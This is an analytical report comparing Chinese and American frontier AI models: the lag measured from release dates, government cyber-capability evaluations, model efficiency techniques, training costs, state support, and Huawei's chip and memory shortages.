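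Neither strictly compares China with America. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the lag of open-weight models would drop to zero and China's would not change. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The open-weight lag can also overstate China's, because some Chinese models are closed. In Stanford HAI's Arena figures from March, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, was 49 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, while ByteDance's closed model was 39 points behind. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its service in October, before releasing the weights, so China's lag at that level was shorter than 64 days.

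### Tests of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI have tested how well several Chinese models can break into computers. They tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The top American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

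The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models had done so six and seven times.

These results were preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers would have got weaker results from those models. Even so, Kimi K3 did far worse here than on general benchmarks, where Raschka puts it 95 days behind at the time its weights were released. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests distillation as a reason,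 since Anthropic's filters would have kept most hacking answers out of any training data that Moonshot took from Claude.

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The low end of the range comes from 70 short tasks that test single skills, on which GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. The high end comes from The Last Ones, a test network where a model has to plan and act over many steps. There, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this second comparison less weight because it has fewer test networks than short tasks. It also says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

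Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better than Kimi K3. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 of June 2026, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed a full attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Differences this small could easily be luck, so the results show only that the two are roughly level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into the hardest network, but neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could.

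Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months after Mythos 5 and published its weights about a month later. That lag is within AISI's July range, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's tests show that the lag in hacking fell after 2025 and then stayed about the same. The evidence in other areas is mixed. Epoch AI found that the average lag rose slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and they are too irregular to support a trend.

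Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag grows and shrinks in cycles. An American company jumps ahead with a new kind of progress, such as models that reason at length before answering, and others then work out how it did this and catch up. By their measure, open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that people widely trusted to work as an agent. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each cycle.

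But there have been only three cycles, and the researchers chose the benchmarks and the starting model for each. They considered Opus 4.5 the natural start for the latest cycle, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. Catching up with GPT-5.2 took six months. Their composite score puts Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5, yet they say they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

Simple extrapolation has a poor record here. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a graph of the shrinking lag to forecast that a frontier open-source model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

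### What a constant lag means

A lag of a few months is a larger gap in capability when models improve quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the testing organisation METR, found that the length of task that models can do is doubling about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and a model can "do" tasks of a given length if it succeeds at half of them.

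At that rate, a model m months behind can do tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(m/3.6), or about 1.8 for three months and 4.7 for eight. If the best American models could do tasks that take a person 24 hours, a rival three months behind could do tasks of about 13 hours, and one eight months behind, about 5 hours.

With a constant lag, this ratio stays the same while the difference in hours doubles every 3.6 months. If progress speeds up, the lag in months can shrink without the follower getting any closer in ability. For some purposes, only the lag in months matters. For example, a company that wants to find the flaws in its software before attackers can use an equally good model has the length of the lag to do it, whatever the ratio.

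The calculation assumes that Chinese models follow the same curve as American ones, only later, and that a lag measured on other tests applies to long software tasks. CAISI's and AISI's results suggest that Chinese models may be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the factor would be larger.

### Unreleased models

All of these lags are calculated from release dates, but AI companies can use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did, according to scaling01. The public first got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff. An earlier example is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

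Chinese companies must also have their models for some time before release. The real lag between the models companies have internally is the public lag plus the time American companies hold their models before release, minus the time Chinese companies hold theirs. If Anthropic typically holds a model for 105 days and Moonshot holds one for 30, a public lag of 93 days would mean a real lag of 168. If both hold their models equally long, the public figure is right. scaling01 thinks American companies do more safety testing and that this could add about a month.

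Nobody has published the figures that would settle how far Chinese models trail American ones, and companies have good reasons not to. METR came closer than most outsiders when it examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

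## How Chinese companies and the state build models close to the best

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier with far less money and computing power, partly because they are trying to match abilities that someone else's model already has. The first company to reach a new level of ability has to work without knowing which approach will succeed, or whether any will.

### Why following is cheaper

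A follower can skip most of the failed attempts. Suppose an idea for improving a model costs $20 million to test at full scale, and one idea in five works. A pioneer will spend $100 million on average to find one that works, while a follower that knows which idea worked will spend $20 million.

Even a follower that knows only that something worked can commit money to the search with less risk. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model that reasoned at length before answering, and kept most of its methods secret. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model, R1-Lite, ten weeks later and the full R1 in January 2025, according to its release list (DeepSeek, 2026).

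The methods are often public. Moonshot trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, a published procedure for adjusting a model's parameters (*Kimi K2*, 2025). DeepSeek then adopted Muon for its V4 models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a way of compressing memory that DeepSeek had published. So Chinese companies learn from each other as well as from American companies. Training on the answers of a rival's model may save a company even more work, though companies dispute how much of this happens.

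Waiting also makes the same result cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $100 today will cost about $43 in four months and $28 in six. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* cites an older estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or roughly 19-fold a year. Both estimates are for running models rather than training them, so they are only a rough guide to what a follower saves in training.

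### Engineering that saves computing power

Chinese companies have a stronger reason than American ones to use compute efficiently. The same study of containment found that Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into compressing models and running them efficiently after Washington restricted chip exports in October 2022. The timing suggests that chip scarcity was a cause, but ChatGPT came out the following month and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on.

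The mixture-of-experts design saves the most computation. In Kimi K3, nearly every layer contains 896 small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores all 896 and selects the 16 with the highest scores, which run alongside two shared experts that are always used. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of the model's code and technical report, gives a total of 2.78 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of which are used for each token. Using all of them would take about 27 times as much arithmetic, but this overstates the saving because a model that did so would probably also be more capable.

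Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, so the router picks them even more often, while others learn nothing. The other chips also have to wait for the ones that hold the busy experts. DeepSeek addressed this in V3 by lowering the scores of overloaded experts, and raising those of underused ones, by a small fixed amount after each training step. With 896 experts, fixed steps either overshoot or take too long. Moonshot instead uses the scores from a whole batch of tokens to calculate the adjustment that would give each expert its share.

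Attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones, also takes a lot of computation. For every token, the model computes a query (which describes the information to look for), a key (which queries are matched against) and a value (the information to pass on). Standard attention compares the newest token's query, q, with the key kᵢ of every token so far, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the values vᵢ using those weights. The millionth token therefore needs a million comparisons, and doubling the length of a text quadruples the total work. The model must also keep all those keys and values in memory.

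Kimi K3 mostly avoids this by using a form of linear attention, which takes the match q · kᵢ itself as the weight. The sum over earlier tokens can then be rearranged:

Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = qᵀS, where S = Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ.

S does not depend on the query, so the model can add each token to S once and then discard the token's key and value. In Kimi K3, each S is a grid of 128 by 128 numbers, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. Recall becomes less precise beyond 128 tokens, because the keys then have to overlap. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, reduces this problem by letting old entries fade and by erasing whatever a new key would overlap with. Moonshot also kept standard attention in 24 of the 93 layers so that the model can still retrieve exact details.

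With this design, a million-token conversation takes up about 28 gigabytes of memory. If all 93 layers used the same compressed form of standard attention as those 24, it would take up about 107 gigabytes, three quarters of the memory of an H200.

DeepSeek used a different method for V4, which merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, uses only the most relevant merged entries. With a context of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the memory for stored entries that its predecessor V3.2 needed, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

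Companies also save memory by storing parameters less precisely. Developers have usually stored each parameter in 16 bits. Four bits take a quarter of the space but can represent only 16 values, so developers give each small block of parameters its own scale factor. They also round the parameters during training, which lets the model adapt to the rounding errors. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way from the start of post-training. At four bits, its parameters fill the memory of about ten H200s instead of forty, although Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run it efficiently.

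DeepSeek V4 also stores most of its experts' parameters in four bits each. This saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic on current chips, because they multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The most famous figure for cheap Chinese AI dates from December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek's technical report gave the training time as 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

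2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

The chip-hours are believable because they imply an ordinary computing rate for a large training run. V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, a third of an H800's theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision.

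But $5.6 million covers only one successful training run, with the chips priced at an assumed rental rate. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, data collection, the further training that produced R1, and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at $30,000 each. The $5.6 million is therefore not comparable to an American company's annual budget, which covers the whole business.

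DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The same method gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for its training, about three times V3's total. At V3's training speed and rental price, the run would cost about $16 million.

Some American companies use far more compute than this. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest American and Chinese totals in public data for 2025. The American total is about 33 times the Chinese one.

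The falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance cannot explain all of this difference. Even if that cost fell 13-fold a year and Qwen3-Max were six months behind Grok 4, the decline would account for a factor of only 3.6, leaving a factor of about nine. Better engineering could explain some of the rest, as could training on American models' answers. Qwen3-Max may also have been more than six months behind, and Grok 4's training may have been wasteful, since far smaller American models matched it on several tests.

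### How Moonshot made Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot made Kimi K3 so large because it expected open-weight models to become more and more alike, and to fall further behind the best closed models, unless someone scaled up pre-training as well as post-training. The company argued that developers of open-weight models had improved their post-training quickly, but that most of their models still had about a trillion parameters.

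Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion were active. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion, so each token of training takes more than three times as much arithmetic. Moonshot reports on its product site, Kimi (2026), that by its own measurement "scaling efficiency" improved about 2.5-fold, meaning the new design and training methods need about 40% of the compute to reach a given quality. If the two factors multiply, training K3 on as many tokens as K2 would be equivalent to using K2's methods with about eight times the original compute. Moonshot therefore used its efficiency gains to build a much stronger model rather than to use less compute.

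Another change affects how information passes between layers. Most models add each layer's output to a running total, which dilutes the output of early layers. Kimi K3 groups its layers into blocks and lets later layers draw selectively on the blocks' outputs.

In post-training, Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models, one for each combination of three fields (general tasks, coding and agent work) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained a single model to imitate all nine. For much of the training, the model attempted tasks inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where it could run programs safely. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and testing.

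An early version of Kimi K3 also helped to build the final one, doing most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip carries out a calculation. In a test that Moonshot reported, Kimi K3 rewrote the kernel for DeepSeek's attention method and cut its running time by 55%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Kimi, Moonshot used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, across hundreds of fields at once. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives independent results for both models. The score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a command line, but only from 23% to 25% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems.

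The difference is consistent with the method, since a company can generate programming tasks in bulk and check the answers automatically, whereas new problems in research physics are hard to write and mark. Moonshot improved its model substantially in about three months without pre-training a new one, which suggests how a company short of compute can keep up between expensive pre-training runs.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax

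The other leading companies have made similar choices, especially in how few parameters they activate:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
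| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion (input), 16 billion (output) | 1.4%, 2.9% |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 3.0% |
| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2.4% |

DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1 Flash, uses 8 billion active parameters for input and 16 billion for output (DeepSeek, 2026). This suits agents, which read much more than they write. To read 100,000 tokens and write 5,000, V4.1 Flash needs about a sixth of the arithmetic that V4 Pro does, not counting attention. DeepSeek still reports better benchmark results for V4.1 Flash than for V4 Pro.

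*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported that in July 2026, a new round of post-training lifted DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model past V4 Pro on independent tests, with no change to Flash's design.

Some Chinese companies distil their own specialist models into a single model. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. A single model then wrote its own answers, and DeepSeek trained it to choose tokens more as the specialists would. Moonshot's nine teacher models serve the same purpose, and Luong reports that Z.ai also trained and merged specialists for an earlier GLM model.

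Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has the same total size as its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, but 71 billion active parameters instead of 95 billion. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, it also used 24–35% fewer tokens per task, and the cost per task fell by 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Using fewer active parameters and fewer tokens would cut the computation per task by roughly half. Alibaba also lowered its prices, which may explain some of the remaining fall in cost.

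Z.ai appears to serve GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision. CAISI's tests of the 8-bit version reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks, which suggests that the reduced precision did little harm to performance.

MiniMax used to specialise in small, fast models. Its M2.5 activated 10 billion parameters, and M3 activated at most about 23 billion, judging by a comparison in *K2-Horizon* (2026), another model family's technical report. M4 activates 66 billion. MiniMax, like Moonshot, now uses much more compute per token than it did a year ago, so efficient design has not removed the need for chips.

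### Where the money comes from

The 23-to-one ratio of American to Chinese private investment in 2025 leaves out several of the main ways Chinese developers pay for models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan can use profits from their other businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. The ratio also excludes government money and sales of shares on stock exchanges. The American total is similarly incomplete, because Google and Meta pay for their models mostly out of their own revenue.

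Capital spending, which includes data centres and chips, gives a smaller ratio. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, a ratio of about nine to one. But Luong does not name ByteDance among the Chinese companies, and Bank of America put China's spending that year as high as $98 billion, which would make the ratio less than four to one. The American advantage is large on any of these measures, but its size is quite uncertain.

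Chinese laboratories have also turned to the stock market earlier than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so, and MiniMax raised $619 million there. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at listing to $65 billion in mid-July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. A higher share price lets a company raise more cash when it sells new shares. Issuing new shares worth 5% of Z.ai would have raised $350 million in January and $3.25 billion in July. The company has announced plans for a second listing, in Shanghai. However, its valuation depends on investors' expectations, and this source of money could disappear quickly if those expectations fell.

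### How far the state directs the effort

The Chinese government has a long series of plans for AI, and Western politicians often describe Chinese AI as a state project. The national plan of 2017 called for AI in manufacturing, health care, transport, public administration and the military. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 made widespread use of AI the central aim and set targets for industry, science and public services. Five-year plans have called for technological self-reliance since 2016. The Communist Party's proposals for the current plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, called for full implementation of AI Plus and "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

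These documents mostly cover using AI and securing its inputs. They do not specify how many experts a company should put in a model or whether it should use its chips for pre-training. In 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot made nearly opposite design choices. DeepSeek focused on processing long texts efficiently and on using fewer active parameters, while Moonshot focused on size. A government directing both companies would have had little reason to fund the two experiments separately while chips were scarce.

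The state also did a poor job of predicting which companies would matter. In 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms. Of these, only Alibaba now makes one of the leading models described here. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not yet exist. Gul describes dozens of Chinese developers, including the phone maker Xiaomi, that have very different origins and compete as fiercely with each other as with foreign rivals.

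The timing also casts doubt on central direction. AI Plus called for a thriving open-source ecosystem seven months after R1 had made open Chinese models famous. Chinese officials had encouraged open-source software for years before that, but the American government had too, so official encouragement alone cannot explain why Chinese companies went further than American ones.

Still, the state provides real help. Luong reports that governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and that Beijing subsidises customers' access to models because Chinese buyers are reluctant to pay for software. In March 2025, the national planning agency announced a state-backed venture fund that aims to attract about a trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years, though the fund also covers other fields, such as quantum computing. Z.ai took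 money from state investors in Hangzhou the same month. The company began at Tsinghua, a public university, and its technical report *GLM-5* (2026) lists the Tsinghua professor Jie Tang as an adviser.

Cheap electricity makes little difference to the cost of training. Suppose each of the chips that trained DeepSeek V3 drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, and electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The whole run would have used about $312,000 of electricity. Halving that bill would have saved $156,000, less than 3% of the run's $5.6 million cost. The subsidy is worth more to a company that runs less efficient Chinese chips around the clock for millions of users.

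On this evidence, officials make AI cheaper to build and use and set the legal limits on it, while companies decide which models to make. The state's influence could grow as models get larger. DeepSeek could train V3 on 2,048 chips without asking the government for much, but a company that wants to pre-train a model several times the size of Kimi K3 will need a great many chips and a lot of electricity, and the state has much more control over both.

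## The shortage of computing power and China's attempt to make its own chips

China has enough electricity for very large AI data centres but too few chips to fill them. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions on computing power (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). A year later, Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips around the world because demand at home exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

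### What self-reliance requires

A country is self-reliant in AI chips to the extent that it could keep making them if every foreign supplier cut it off. To do so, it has to design the chip, manufacture the processor, supply the memory, build the machines that the factories use, and write the software that developers need. The scarcest part limits output, so if Chinese factories could make processors for three million chips a year but memory for only 240,000, they would finish 240,000 chips. A country could also make every part itself and still lack parity because its chips were slower than its rivals'.

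Nvidia leads in chip design. China has several capable designers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, but they are limited mostly by what the factories can make for them.

SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, has to make chips without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Those machines print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while SMIC's older machines use 193-nanometre light. To print finer details, SMIC exposes the same layer several times with shifted patterns, which takes longer and adds chances for error. Epoch AI reports that SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had completed a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen. Epoch AI expects Chinese production machines only after 2030, and expects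 TSMC to keep its two-to-one density advantage until then.

SMIC's other difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. If defects occur at random with density D, a chip of area A has no defects with probability e^(−DA), so yield falls quickly as chips get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² processor would have a yield of only 12%.

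This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip has smaller processor dies (pieces of silicon). The Ascend 910C of 2025 had two dies of about 665 mm² each, and many of these dies came from TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026 relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 mm². In Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. The 70% starting point is an assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's factories, but smaller dies would raise the yield at any defect density.

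High-bandwidth memory is currently the scarcest part. The Chinese makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, are about two generations behind the Korean and American leaders, and Huawei has relied on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share during 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume and Huawei had not named the source of the memory it was shipping.

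In early December, Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own high-bandwidth memory, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). In February 2027, Huawei's researchers will present a new memory design with a 4,096-bit connection to the processor, twice as wide as in HBM4, the newest international standard. The wider connection can carry the same data with each wire running at half the speed, which is easier to manufacture. But a conference paper does not show that Huawei can produce millions of stacks.

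AI companies have pushed Nvidia's chip software, CUDA, to its limits for years and helped improve it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described Chinese chip software as unstable and badly documented. Chinese developers could now improve CANN in the same way, because the shortage of Nvidia chips gives them a reason to write software for Huawei's chips.

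Huawei also plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of processor on another, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. It calls this LogicFolding. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, had 54% more transistors per unit of area and used 41% less power. China can still buy most of the machines that bond the layers, because American rules don't cover them. But large AI chips are much harder to stack, because both layers have to work. At Epoch AI's example yields, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1–2% of two-layer 800 mm² chips. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend AI chip for 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack much denser layers in 2028.

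### An Ascend chip beside an Nvidia chip

Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The H200 has the same processor speed but more memory.

| Chip | Year | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
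| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

By this measure the Ascend 950 is slower than its predecessor, as its smaller dies would suggest. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 950, because the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode and is scored on 16-bit arithmetic. Unlike the 910C, the 950 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, but the B300 does so nearly seven times as fast.

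Huawei made two versions of the 950 to save scarce high-bandwidth memory. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, so the chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations. When the model writes, the chip must fetch the parameters again for every token, so it needs faster memory. Huawei therefore put the high-bandwidth memory in the 950DT, which is meant for writing, and gave the 950PR, which is meant for reading, slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity.

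Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. At those prices, the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Ascend may therefore be reasonable value for the writing stage, which depends mostly on bandwidth.

Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that each 910C is a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell, but that the whole system is almost twice as fast as Nvidia's because it has five times as many chips.

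Larger groups of chips are harder to connect. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD can join up to 8,192 chips, but only in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested. Mixture-of-experts models suit such a system fairly well, because the experts can be spread over many chips and the messages between them are small. Huawei has not published figures on how fast distant chips can communicate, so it is hard to tell how much of the theoretical speed a customer would get.

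### How large the shortage is

Satellite photographs give the best view of what Huawei has built. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. They identified the cooling units on its buildings, estimated how much heat these could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI servers. The figure falls to 170 megawatts after allowing for empty racks and one building that had not yet opened, according to Epoch AI's database entry on the site, *Huawei Horinger*. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were inside from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened.

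They estimate that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top is only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. They found just two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, with Ascend 950DTs in a new building.

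Horinger also uses much more power per unit of computing power. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It has 14 times Horinger's computing power, so it draws about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 at Horinger. Huawei's approach of joining more and weaker chips therefore uses about two and a half times as much electricity for the same theoretical speed.

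China can afford the extra electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the additional 1.3 kilowatts costs about 10 cents an hour, compared with the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a comparable Nvidia chip. The total demand is also modest. At Horinger's rate, all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, a little more than twice San Diego's average demand. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's enormous construction of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap. Cheap, plentiful power makes inefficient chips practical to run, but it doesn't increase the number of chips.

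That number is small compared with Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia 5.9 million, worth 23 million. Epoch AI built up the Huawei figure from the memory that was available. Multiplying its chip counts by their speeds shows how much still depends on foreign parts:

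| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, mostly stockpiled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

More than 40% of this output relies on foreign memory. The chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory amount to about half a percent of Nvidia's output. Downing reports that no Chinese company makes such memory in volume, which suggests that even this figure may be too high. Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate for smuggling is very uncertain.

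Chinese memory production is growing fast, but not fast enough for Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia soon. Each company's output of computing power is its usable memory multiplied by the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Counting only Chinese memory, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 advantage at 73-fold in memory and 2.7-fold in computing power per gigabyte, or about 200-fold overall. By 2028 the memory advantage should shrink to 11-fold while the advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9-fold, leaving a gap of about 100-fold. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than Nvidia is producing in 2026.

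The gap looks smaller in memory bandwidth, which is more relevant to running models. By that measure, Huawei's output with Chinese high-bandwidth memory is about 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

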